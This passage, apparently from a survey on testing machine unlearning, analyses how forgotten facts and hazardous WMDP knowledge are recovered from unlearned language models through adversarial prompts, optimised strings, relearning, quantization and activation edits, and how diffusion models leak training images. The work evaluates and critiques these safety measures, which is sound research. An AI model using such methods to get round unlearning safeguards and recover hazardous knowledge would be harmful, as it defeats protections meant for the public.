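The direct-question prompts also asked for a full factual answer, and the second model could revise them after a failure, so their high score does not mean that one plain question recovers the answer four times out of five. The study gives no attack success rate for a single unmodified question under the same judge. The nearest comparison comes from Rybak and colleagues, who tested the same four methods. Their results are in the first three rows of this table, and those of Gupta and colleagues are in the last two.

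| Test | AltPO | NPO | SimNPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question (1B model, 400 questions) | 1.5% | 4.75% | 2.0% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 sampled answers | 13.25% | 18.75% | 45.25% | 1.75% |
| Search over prompts | 30.0% | 36.25% | 60.0% | 16.5% |
| Direct questions with retries (3B model, 40 questions) | 80.0% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Average of eight prompt families | 75.3% | 72.8% | 74.7% | 84.3% |

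RMU was the most resistant of the four methods in one study and the least resistant in the other. The models, forget sets and training settings differ, so the studies don't strictly contradict each other. But a jump from 0.25% to 82.5% for direct questions is large enough that the judge and the retries are worth checking.

### Auditing the judge

Gupta and colleagues checked the judge by having one author read ten responses without seeing the judge's scores. The author agreed with the judge's verdict in seven cases. Ten cases are too few to estimate the judge's accuracy. Even if the sample had been random, seven agreements would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. The researchers instead chose the responses to cover all four methods and all eight families.

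One question is about the occupations of an invented author's parents, who are a florist and a game developer. A model answered that they were an architect and a journalist. The judge scored this 0.739, well above the threshold, although both occupations are wrong. Eleven of the reference answer's 14 words appear in the response in the same order, so the shared sentence structure probably raised the score.

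This case also weakens another check the researchers cite in the judge's support, the correlation of 0.924 between its scores and ROUGE-L across all 1,280 responses. ROUGE-L also rewards shared sentence structure, so the two may correlate because they make the same mistake.

The threshold of 0.2 causes errors too. A response that correctly described an author's identity and then added several sentences of disclaimers scored 0.190 and counted as clean. Another response listed three programming manuals that the author never wrote and scored 0.189. A statement that the model had no details about the author scored 0.150. The judge therefore can't reliably separate leaks from harmless answers near the threshold, and no other threshold would have matched the reader's judgments in more than eight of the ten cases.

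The original model's score is further evidence of the same problem. Although the model had trained on all 40 answers, one in eight of its responses did not count as leaks. The practical maximum score is therefore about 87.5% rather than 100%, and a model may reach it while answering some questions wrongly.

### What a model without the data would score

Gupta and colleagues report attack success for the four unlearned models and the original model, but not for a retrained model, although they used results from a retrained model to calculate Forget Quality. Readers therefore cannot tell how successful the same attack would be against a model that was never trained on the information to be forgotten.

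In the paper's leading example, an appeal to authority got the SimNPO model to say that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait. The judge gave this answer a perfect score, and SimNPO's Forget Quality was 0.999. But "Al-Kuwaiti" means "the Kuwaiti", so a model that had never seen the author's biography would probably give the same answer. That guess would also match the reference answer word for word, since the reference answer mostly repeats the words of the question.

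Other answers are just as easy to guess. The audit counts a model's statement that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is male as a clear leak. Another question asks how Nikolai Abilov's LGBTQ+ identity has influenced his work, which reveals the answer to a separate question about how he identifies.

But guessing doesn't explain every leak. When asked how the professions of Abilov's parents influenced his writing, the NPO model output the 27-word reference sentence word for word, including the father's artistic skills and the mother's sociological expertise. The prompt contained neither detail. A model without the data would have almost no chance of producing that sentence, so this shows that NPO left some of the information in the model.

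The researchers also compared which responses scored highly under each unlearning method, and found weak correlations, between −0.022 and 0.290. This is some evidence against guessing as the main explanation, because a question whose answer is easy to guess should be easy for all four models. But an unreliable judge would also produce weak correlations.

The missing baseline could change the conclusion. If a retrained model scored 30% under the same attack, the original model would lead it by 57.5 percentage points, and about three quarters of that lead would remain after NPO. If the retrained model scored 70%, the lead would be 17.5 points, and only 16% of it would remain. A baseline that high is possible, since the retrained model in Reisizadeh and colleagues' sampling experiments reached 62% within 128 answers.

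To measure the baseline, a tester should run the whole search again on a retrained model, with the same number of attempts. Reusing the prompts that worked on the unlearned model could make the baseline too low, because the search selected them for working on that model and they may do worse on any other.

### Translated questions

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked the four unlearned models without any adversarial framing. Of the 1,116 responses, 33 (2.95%) counted as leaks. They conclude that adversarial English prompts expose far more than plain questions in other languages, but warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

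The tests differ in several ways at once. No second model revised the translated questions after a failure, and a response counted as a leak only if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. If the reference answers stayed in English, a correct answer in Arabic would share almost no words with them and score close to zero. The results fit this explanation, since Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no leaks, Chinese had one per model, and German had the most, at 10%.

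The study also reports no result for the original model on translated questions. A small model that learned about an author in English may be unable to answer in Hindi even before unlearning, in which case its failure to answer in Hindi afterward is not evidence of forgetting. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that the unlearned information stays hidden in other languages. A fairer test would use the same judge for every language and include both the original and the retrained model.

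### Prompts that carry the answer

Rybak and colleagues reason that no prompt should reliably make a model produce information it has forgotten. This can only be true if the prompts are restricted, because a model trained on no data about Anna Weber will still produce her address if the prompt contains it. Less obvious hints can have the same effect, so a tester needs to know how much information the prompt supplies.

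Feng and colleagues examined this problem in an attack that Łucki and colleagues published in 2024. The attack optimises a string of 100 tokens and places it before every WMDP question about hazardous biology. The string is usually meaningless to a human reader, but it raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55%.

Feng and colleagues compared the information the string could hold with the information in the answers. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so choosing one token takes log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, and 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits. Choosing one of four options takes two bits. Specifying 55% of the answers to about 1,300 questions therefore takes

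1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

So the string is long enough, in principle, to contain the answers. It doesn't need to contain all of them, because the model can guess the rest. Storing 40% of the answers takes only about 1,040 bits, and a model that has those and guesses the others will get 55% right.

A string with room for the answers may still not contain them. Łucki and colleagues optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, so the search did not use most of the answers directly. Those answers could have entered the string only indirectly, for example through the original model, whose internal activity also guided the search. The unlearned model would then have to decode the string and match each answer to the right question.

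Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted to the answers. They used this copy and seven questions to optimise a string, then gave the string to the ordinary model, which had not had this extra training. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge about the forget set. Another explanation is that the string made the small model better at using knowledge it already had to answer multiple-choice questions. Repeating the experiment with a string trained on wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations. If that string still raised accuracy on the real answers, it could not be supplying them. Until someone rules out injection, a higher score after optimising a prompt is not conclusive evidence that an unlearned model kept the knowledge.

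### Limiting the information in a prompt

Feng and colleagues propose that testers add as little information as possible, and set and disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may supply. As a rough measure, they count the bits in the prompt, which gives an upper bound because most of the bits in an ordinary prompt have nothing to do with the secret.

The budget should also cover the search itself. In Rybak and colleagues' method, the model that writes the prompts is given the correct answer, so its prompts can contain hints. Even without hints, selecting the best of 4,220 prompts can convey up to log₂ 4,220, or about 12 bits. That is far too little to spell out a home address but more than enough to identify one of four options.

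The same researchers' highest score, 93%, comes from multiple-choice questions on WMDP. Their search used the correct letter for each question to find a prompt that made the model favour it. With enough prompts, a model with no knowledge of biology might also change its answer to the correct letter. Models trained with two of the six unlearning methods stayed at 31% and 33%, so the high scores may partly reflect real differences between the models. Telling how much would require running the same search on a model that lacks the knowledge.

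Questions can also contain their own answers. Sinha and colleagues' instructions for writing questions include an example question about whether Minerva McGonagall taught Transfiguration to Harry Potter. The question states the whole fact, so a model that tends to answer "yes" would appear to have retained it even if unlearning had removed it.

Qian and colleagues tested prompts that emphasise key words already in the question, which can't supply a missing answer. For direct questions after NPO, these prompts recovered 31% of the apparently forgotten answers from their 8-billion-parameter model, 25% from the 14-billion model and 34% from the 32-billion model. These rates are lower than many reported for optimised attacks, but they are easier to interpret because guessing and judge errors are the only explanations other than retained knowledge.

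Another approach is to compare the length of the prompt with the length of the text it produces. The adversarial compression ratio is

ACR = number of tokens in the target text / number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

A ratio of output length to prompt length well above 1 suggests that the model supplied much of the text itself. Feng and colleagues recommend this as a strict test: they would conclude that unlearning has failed if a short prompt produces a long passage exactly, while a low ratio leaves the question open. The test suits verbatim passages better than short facts. When the answer is only two or three tokens long, adding or removing one prompt token changes the ratio greatly, and the model may have guessed the answer.

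### Changing the form of the answer

The same attack can give different results depending on whether the model chooses a letter or writes free text. Feng and colleagues put an optimised string in front of each WMDP biology question, and an unlearned model chose the right letter 53.9% of the time. When they scored its free-text answers, accuracy was 26.3%, hardly higher than without the string. The attack had made the model better at selecting the right letter, but not much better at providing the hazardous information a malicious user would want.

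The answer format can change which unlearning method looks better. In another test, Feng and colleagues searched for short strings that would make a model give the correct answer. When the model had to choose a letter, the search succeeded slightly less often on models unlearned with RMU and NPO than on the original. When it had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the success rate, while NPO tended to raise it above the original model's. Feng and colleagues recommend testing unlearned models in several formats and publishing all the results.

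Multiple-choice scores can also understate how much a model still knows. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested publicly available models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when asked to choose a letter. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the correct text first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

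A score of 25% when the model chooses answers by letter can't show that the knowledge is gone. Comparing the model's preferences among the answer texts needs a baseline too, since it may prefer the correct option because the wrong ones are implausible or oddly worded. This comparison also doesn't measure leakage, because the tester supplies the correct answer and checks only whether the model prefers it.

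### Recovering a fact from related facts

An attacker may be able to infer a forgotten fact from related facts that the model still produces. If a model's output no longer includes the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but still includes the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, anyone can infer that it is a volcano. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this kind of inference remains possible in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*.

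They chose 200 facts that each of two models knew, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion, and applied five unlearning methods. For each fact, they used a public database to find related statements and asked the unlearned model whether each was true, with the options "yes", "no" and "unknown". They kept the statements that the model affirmed with enough confidence. Their measure of confidence was the entropy of the three answer probabilities:

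H = −(P_yes · log₂ P_yes + P_no · log₂ P_no + P_unknown · log₂ P_unknown)

An entropy of zero means that the model is certain. The researchers kept a statement if the model chose "yes" and the entropy was at most 1, the value for an even split between "yes" and one other answer. A stronger language model then rated, from 0 to 5, how well the forgotten fact followed from the remaining statements. Unlearning effectiveness is the average relative fall in this rating:

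effectiveness = average of (rating before − rating after) / rating before

In one case, a model had to forget that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. The model's entropy for this fact rose from 0.252 to 1.127, so a direct test would count the fact as forgotten. But the model still affirmed that the architects were known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the missing fact from these two statements. The inference is plausible but not certain, because a company can own a building that another firm designed.

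When Wei and colleagues took related facts into account, the measured effectiveness of unlearning fell by at least 20% in most of their tests. These are relative changes, and some are large only because unlearning had achieved so little to begin with. One method's effectiveness fell by 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007. A more meaningful example is a form of gradient difference whose effectiveness fell from 0.433 to 0.324, and which left the model's answers about 99% of neighbouring facts unchanged.

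Methods that were better at preventing inference often damaged neighbouring knowledge. SCRUB's effectiveness on one model fell only from 0.963 to 0.941, but it changed the model's answers about 39% of the neighbouring facts. Such damage is hard to avoid because the facts that support an inference are often ones the developer wants to keep.

The judge's ratings might have relied on prior knowledge of the forgotten facts instead of inference from the statements provided. To test for this, the researchers read its reasoning for 50 facts and found that it used only those statements. Its ratings also correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students. The judge sometimes found connections among 50 to 100 statements that the students had missed, but it sometimes missed chains of several steps.

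The result contradicts a claim that a determined user can't recover the forgotten fact, and it suggests that the developer has not removed the whole concept. It is still compatible with a claim that the model behaves as if it had never seen the fact, because a retrained model might also know the two facts about Brookfield and allow the same inference.

### Questions that require several steps

Testers can ask the unlearned model a question that requires it to combine related facts, instead of collecting the facts and drawing the inference themselves. Several benchmarks do this with chains of facts, like Qian and colleagues' questions about continents. Their benchmark adds five other structures, including questions that apply a general rule to a case, refer to someone by another name, or rule out alternatives until one is left.

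Forgetting is measured as one minus the ratio of the model's accuracy after unlearning to its accuracy before. This score is also called Forget Quality, but it is unrelated to TOFU's metric of the same name, which is a p-value. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a method that subtracts the weight changes learned from the forget set scored 63.5% on chain questions but only 27.6% on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. A benchmark that used only chain questions would have made this method look much more successful. Another method scored −54.8% on questions that apply a general rule, which means the model answered about one and a half times as many correctly after unlearning as before.

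The structures also differ in how much they help the model. If a question rules out all the alternatives but one, a model that never learned the fact may often get it right. Suppose the original model answers 90% of such questions correctly, and a retrained model answers 60% correctly by elimination. Perfect forgetting would then score 1 − 60/90, or 33%. On the Llama model, gradient ascent, NPO and the weight-subtraction method scored between 31% and 35% on these questions. Qian and colleagues treat such low scores as a sign that the knowledge resisted unlearning, but without a retrained model's accuracy on the same questions, we can't tell whether the knowledge remained or was completely forgotten.

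## Tests on the weights and internal activity

A model may still hold information that no prompt has drawn out. An evaluator with the weights can look for it by altering the model or reading its internal activity.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal as zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the fact to be forgotten. Suppose a model learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and a developer then made it forget the year. If the true year had been 1949, the original training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the year only if nobody can tell from the final weights whether the model learned 1948 or 1949. Nobody can calculate the mutual information for a real model, so practical tests look for signs that it is above zero. A test that finds none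 may have been too weak.

### Relearning

In a relearning test, the evaluator fine-tunes the unlearned model on a few examples, then asks about facts that the examples don't contain. Developers usually suppress many facts at once, so training that undoes the suppression of some may undo it for the rest.

The best-known early result comes from Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They studied a version of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned hazardous biology through RMU. It scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 64.4% for the original model. After fine-tuning on five samples from the forget set, it scored 62.4%. Ten samples from the retain set, which has no overlap with the forget set, brought it to 61.6%. (Feng and colleagues later attributed the 62.4% to retain-set samples,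 but that figure belongs to the forget-set samples.)

After training on five samples, the model answered over 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly. Five samples can hardly teach a model so many answers, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. Ordinary refusal training, which Łucki and colleagues did with direct preference optimization (DPO), was almost as easy to undo. Ten retain-set samples raised the DPO model's score from 27.9% to 57.0%. NPO was somewhat harder to undo, with a score of 52.7%, but 1,000 retain-set samples fully restored the scores for all three methods.

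Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested facts that are much harder to guess. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten TOFU authors, then retrained it on questions and answers about those authors, leaving out every pair that mentioned a chosen book. Asked to complete a list of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's most famous books, the unlearned model wrote "Tensor Law". After relearning, it correctly gave the excluded title, "Le Petit Sultan". When the unlearning had been light, relearning recovered the titles more than 70% of the time. Longer unlearning made them harder to recover.

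Hu and colleagues suggest that unlearning lowers the probability of each token in a text but leaves the associations between tokens in place. To test this, they trained a model on lists of first names in which "Mark" sometimes followed "Anthony", then made it unlearn the lists until it no longer produced the pair. They then trained it on the same lists cut off right after "Anthony". The model produced the pair again for every test prompt after 17 training steps if the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, but never produced it again if the pair had occurred only once.

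The form of the relearning examples can matter more than their topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama-2-7B model forget ten TOFU authors, then tested whether it would give their full names after retraining. Training on questions that asked for other authors' names brought the forgotten names back more reliably than training on different questions about the forgotten authors, even though the latter contained the names (one asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born). After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about other authors' names restored the forgotten names within a few updates, while the questions about the forgotten authors restored none.

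Training on unrelated material may restore erased information because it reverses the unlearning step. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined small networks whose weights researchers can interpret. Fine-tuning these networks on unrelated material moved their weights in nearly the opposite direction from the erasure.

Ataee and Triantafillou cite two more results from 2026: Siddiqui and colleagues recovered forgotten knowledge by fine-tuning on the retain set, and Bakman and colleagues did so with a single fine-tuning step. Unlearning methods differ in how fast the knowledge returns. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares several that all started at about 40% accuracy on WMDP. All regained accuracy during a short relearning run, though the paper's own method generally did so more slowly. With image generators, *Memory Self-Regeneration*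 (2025) restored erased concepts from a few pictures of them, but the model could also have learned the concepts anew from those pictures.

### Separating recovery from new learning

The same doubt applies to language models, because fine-tuning can raise a score without recovering anything. Feng and colleagues showed this with a multiple-choice version of TOFU that has ten questions on each of its 200 authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it had no knowledge of the authors to recover.

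Feng and colleagues treat the held-out questions as being about different people, and conclude that regularities in the benchmark let the model generalise from one invented author to another. The model may also have become better at answering multiple-choice questions. If they divided the questions by drawing 500 of the 2,000 at random, about 94% of the invented authors would have at least one question in the training portion, and some held-out answers might follow from those questions. Whichever explanation is right, an evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovery.

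The control is to put a retrained model through the same relearning. Suppose an unlearned model's score rises from 30% to 60%. If the retrained model rises from 30% to 35% on the same examples, about 25 of the 30 points come from information that unlearning left behind. If it rises to 55%, only about five do. The retrained model must also get the same number of attempts, because scores fluctuate during relearning and evaluators tend to report the highest. Deeb and Roger, for instance, tried six learning rates and took the highest accuracy from six epochs.

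For knowledge from a model's original training, there is usually no retrained model. Deeb and Roger's design offers a partial substitute. They choose facts that reveal almost nothing about each other, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century, and make the model forget all of them. They then train it on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. Their measure compares the result with the original model after the same training:

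recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after training / accuracy of the original model after training

Giving the original model the same training cancels out some of the benefit of practising the question format. On Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate was at least 88% for RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers when unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. These figures need adjusting for guessing. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, a model that knows nothing will still score about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% then means that the unlearned model has regained about 80% of the original's lead over guessing.

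Deeb and Roger also checked the test on models whose knowledge they controlled. They invented names with random birth years, trained a model that had never seen them on four fifths of the names, and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so the training taught it little about the held-out birth years. In another check, they taught a model the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, which left the information in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell to 35%, but relearning quickly restored it to 83%, so the test can detect facts that remain hidden in a model.

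For birthdays learned through fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. If the original model knows nearly all the birthdays, a 35% recovery rate is about what the model that never learned them scored. Fine-tuned facts may therefore be easier to remove than facts from the original training, which is a reason for caution with results on TOFU, since it also uses fine-tuned facts.

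The format of the test can also exaggerate recovery. When Feng and colleagues retrained unlearned models on retain-set data, the models' accuracy at choosing the right letter on WMDP questions returned roughly to its original level. Accuracy did not recover in the same way when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead, especially after NPO. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that relearning after RMU easily restored multiple-choice answers, but they could not get the model to complete sentences with the forgotten information. Relearning also tended to need fewer samples when its data had the same format as the unlearning data, so an evaluator who doesn't know how the developer carried out the unlearning may underestimate what remains.

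### When nothing comes back

Relearning may fail only because the evaluator chose the wrong settings. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method intended to make fine-tuning difficult, with many learning rates and training lengths, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. They also acknowledge that their test could miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the network, because undoing the suppression of one fact would then not help recover the others. The test is also unsuitable for general abilities such as programming, which nobody can split into independent facts.

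A model may also fail to relearn because unlearning damaged it. Ataee and Triantafillou tested relearning in 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points. Versions unlearned with gradient ascent, gradient difference and a method called LoKU+FILA regained at most 1.2 points, but their general abilities had already collapsed. Without a test of those abilities, these versions would appear to have forgotten the most. A damaged model can still hold the knowledge, however. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and relearning still brought back much of the forgotten knowledge.

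How well an unlearning method withstands further training, relative to other methods, can depend on the training data. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 methods on WMDP. Without special protection against tampering, NPO and related methods generally withstood fine-tuning on forget-set samples better than RMU did. When the fine-tuning used unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics, RMU held up better than NPO on the multiple-choice measure. A developer could therefore make either method look more durable by reporting only one kind of fine-tuning.

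### Recovery by quantization

Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights with less precision, to save memory. With four bits, each weight can take only 16 values. Suppose these values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.312 to 0.314. Both round to 0.3, so quantization cancels the change. Zhang and colleagues built an attack on this effect. According to Qian and colleagues, the attack assumes that unlearning changes the weights only slightly, because it has to keep the model useful, and that rounding can therefore make the unlearned model identical to the original.

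In practice the match is unlikely to be perfect. If every weight moves by 0.002 and the weights are spread evenly between the permitted values, about one in 50 crosses a rounding boundary and changes by 0.1. The other 49 round to the same value as in the quantized original.

Quantization adds no knowledge, so a hard-to-guess fact that reappears afterward must still have been in the weights. Quantization therefore gives clearer evidence of retained knowledge than relearning does.

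If quantization does not recover the information, the result is harder to interpret, because rounding also damages models. When Fan and colleagues quantized their unlearned models to four bits, those treated with RMU and similar methods scored lower on the hazardous questions. Their general knowledge scores fell considerably further, so the likely cause is a loss of ability rather than more forgetting. Scores for models treated with NPO and related methods changed little. Fan and colleagues also found that unlearning hazardous knowledge on WMDP generally withstood quantization better than unlearning the texts in MUSE.

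### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that an evaluator trains to detect a property from a model's activations. The activations at a given layer form a list of numbers, h, that represents the prompt. The probe computes a score, w · h + b, and the evaluator fits w and b on labelled examples before testing the probe on others. If the probe succeeds, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to detect the property.

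*Suppression is not Deletion* uses probes to test whether four unlearning methods remove knowledge of outdated library functions from code-writing models with about seven billion parameters. At every unlearning checkpoint, the probes distinguished outdated functions from current ones about as well as in the original model. A small amount of fine-tuning also made the models write outdated code again, in two model families and with two libraries.

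The probe result is weaker evidence than the return of the old code. Since the evaluator supplies the labels, the probe may itself learn the distinction, for example from function names in the prompt. Running the same probe on a retrained model would show how much of its accuracy comes from this. A model that reliably avoids outdated functions may also need to recognise them, as an output filter does.

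Probes can also miss information, because they read the activations from one prompt, not the weights. The noise that RMU adds to activations can disrupt a probe just as it disrupts the model's later layers. Łucki and colleagues tested an RMU model with the logit lens, which passes activations from a middle layer through the model's final output step to see which answer they make most likely. Even the best layer gave only 31.8% accuracy, close to chance. The researchers then compared average activations before and after unlearning, and removed the direction in which they differed at each layer. Accuracy rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. The weights had not changed, so the model had held practically all of the knowledge before the direction was removed.

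### Activation patching

Lee and colleagues use activation patching to measure how deeply unlearning has changed a model. They copy internal activity from one model into another and observe the effect on the output. Their Unlearning Depth Score requires the original model, the unlearned model and a retrained model.

The evaluator gives the original model a forget-set question with its correct answer and records the log-probability of the key words, such as a name. Next, the evaluator runs the retrained model on the same text, copies its activations at one layer into the original model, and measures how far the log-probability falls. Call this fall r. A large r means that the original model carries information at this layer that the retrained model lacks. Repeating the step with activations from the unlearned model gives a second fall, u. If the unlearned model has lost the information at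 this layer, u should be as large as r. If the information is intact, u should be close to zero. The score for one question is

depth score = Σ min(max(u, 0), r) / Σ r

where the sums run over all layers with r above 0.05. Suppose r is 0.5, 1 and 2 at three layers, and u is 0.1, 0.4 and 2.3. The score is (0.1 + 0.4 + 2) / 3.5, or 0.71. The last layer looks like that of a model that never saw the data, but most of the information is still present in the earlier ones.

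Lee and colleagues checked the depth score on one-billion-parameter models trained without 10%, 50% or all of the forget set. The models scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1, respectively. Lee and colleagues also compared metrics on TOFU, where the depth score ranked first with an overall result of 0.951, compared with 0.875 for extraction strength.

A low depth score is good evidence that information remains. A high score is weaker evidence that it is gone, because the formula caps u at r. If unlearning fills the activations with noise, copying them into the original model could reduce the log-probability as much as copying the retrained model's activations would, even though the weights still contain the fact. The test also requires a retrained model, which rules it out for most knowledge from a model's original training.

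### Information that someone else has to read out

Probes and patching can detect information that the unlearned model itself cannot use. Patching, for example, copies activations from the unlearned model into the original model, whose later layers still hold the fact. The copied activations might only help those layers identify Anna Weber, and the original model might then supply her address. In that case, the low depth score would mean that the unlearned model can still identify her, but not necessarily that it can output her address.

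Relearning tests usable knowledge more directly because the model has to produce the answer itself, but a model that answers correctly in one format may still not be able to write useful text. Łucki and colleagues found that an optimized prompt restored much of the RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy, but its written answers were often wrong and overconfident.

Whether this difference matters depends on the claim. Someone using a chatbot can't run a probe, so decodable information does not contradict a claim about ordinary use. An attacker with the weights can build the same tools as the evaluator and also fine-tune the model. Hu and colleagues point out that keeping the weights private may not prevent relearning if the provider lets customers fine-tune the model through an online service. If the claim is that the model is as if it had never seen the data, any trace that models retrained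 without the data consistently lack refutes it, whether or not the trace is usable.

### Measuring how much the model changed

TRIAGE, Ataee and Triantafillou's framework, measures how far unlearning has altered a model instead of looking for the forgotten information. Its main measure is based on Fisher information. For each weight θᵢ and a set of texts,

Fᵢ = average over the texts of (∂L / ∂θᵢ)²

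where L is the model's error in predicting a text. A large Fᵢ means that a small change to the weight would strongly affect how well the model predicts those texts. The Fisher shift is the size of the difference between the lists of Fᵢ before and after unlearning, as a percentage of the size of the original list. A second measure uses the diagonal of the Hessian, the second derivatives ∂²L / ∂θᵢ², which describe how sharply the error curves as each weight changes.

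Ataee and Triantafillou calculate both measures on the forget set, on related material that the model should retain, and on Wikipedia text. The table shows Fisher shifts for five of the 12 methods on Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP, along with the accuracy each model regained after relearning.

| Method | Forget set | Related material | Wikipedia | Accuracy regained (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
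| RSV | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.2% | Under 1 |
| RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 27 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.4% | 6.6% | 0.5% | 30 |
| DPO | 7.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% | 6 to 30 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2% | 6.9% | 15.3% | 0 to 1.2 |

RSV hardly changed the model. RMU changed it slightly more on the forget set than on related material. DPO changed it more on the related material, although accuracy on related questions fell by only 6.6%. Gradient ascent affected Wikipedia text most, but that estimate has a 95% margin of about 16 percentage points either way. The Hessian measure is noisier still, shifting by 22% to 29% even for RSV and two other methods that left the model practically unchanged.

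A large shift does not prove removal, because a weight's sensitivity can also change when unlearning suppresses the information or alters the route by which the model expresses it. RMU and Adaptive-RMU produced clear shifts on the forget set, yet relearning restored much of the lost accuracy. Across the 11 models that Ataee and Triantafillou relearned, larger shifts on the forget set tended to go with more recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65). This is partly because methods such as RSV never lowered accuracy, so there was nothing to regain.

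A small shift is also ambiguous. On TOFU and the news part of MUSE, most methods produced shifts close to zero. These methods may have failed, or they may have removed the influence of a few fine-tuning examples, which can require very little change. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore recommend judging such cases by the model's behaviour.

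## Experiments on image generators

Image generators pose the same problem as language models, except that a tester with access to the model can choose the randomness instead of only sampling it. Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available model from 2022.

### From random noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the software mixes a picture x with random noise ε in varying proportions:

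x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

As t rises, a_t falls from 1 to 0, so x_t goes from the clean picture to pure noise. The model learns to predict the noise ε from x_t. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise the model predicts, often in 50 steps. Stable Diffusion works on compressed pictures, so its starting noise has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. A decoder turns the result into a full-size picture.

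The prompt acts at every step. The model makes one prediction with the prompt c and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

prediction used = ε(x_t) + α · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t)]

A larger α pushes the picture harder towards the prompt.

Each seed produces new starting noise, so a prompt's leak probability is the chance that random starting noise leads to a picture of the erased concept.

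### Training images that come back

A search for copied training images gave early evidence that a few samples can miss images a model has memorized. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, 175 million in all. Different seeds normally produce different images, so they looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. They confirmed 94 copies by comparing the results with the training data, then raised the total to 109 by visual inspection, or about one caption in 3,200.

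The true number may be higher. A caption that reproduces its image 1% of the time yields about five copies in 500 pictures and has only about a 3% chance of reaching the required ten.

Imagen, a larger Google model, reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images and 3 of the 500 most unusual. The same approach found none among 10,000 unusual images in Stable Diffusion. The researchers then trained 16 small models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and generated about a million pictures with them. These included copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the data set. Simple pixel distance was unreliable for identifying copies because it matched almost any blue sky with any other.

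Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, achieved a comparable extraction with far fewer runs of the model. Newer systems, including some whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data, still produced largely intact copies of training images. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that such attacks have relied on outside help, such as known captions or access to the training set. If an external tester without that help finds no copies, the result is therefore little evidence that the model cannot produce them.

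### Erasing a concept and testing the result

Copies of single images are a matter of untraining, but most work on image generators tries to remove a whole concept, such as an artist's style or nudity. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential method, ESD. It fine-tunes the model so that its prediction for the concept's name matches

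ε(x_t) − η · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t)]

where both predictions on the right come from the original model and η sets the strength. The minus sign reverses the usual effect of a prompt, so the words "Van Gogh" now steer the picture away from Van Gogh.

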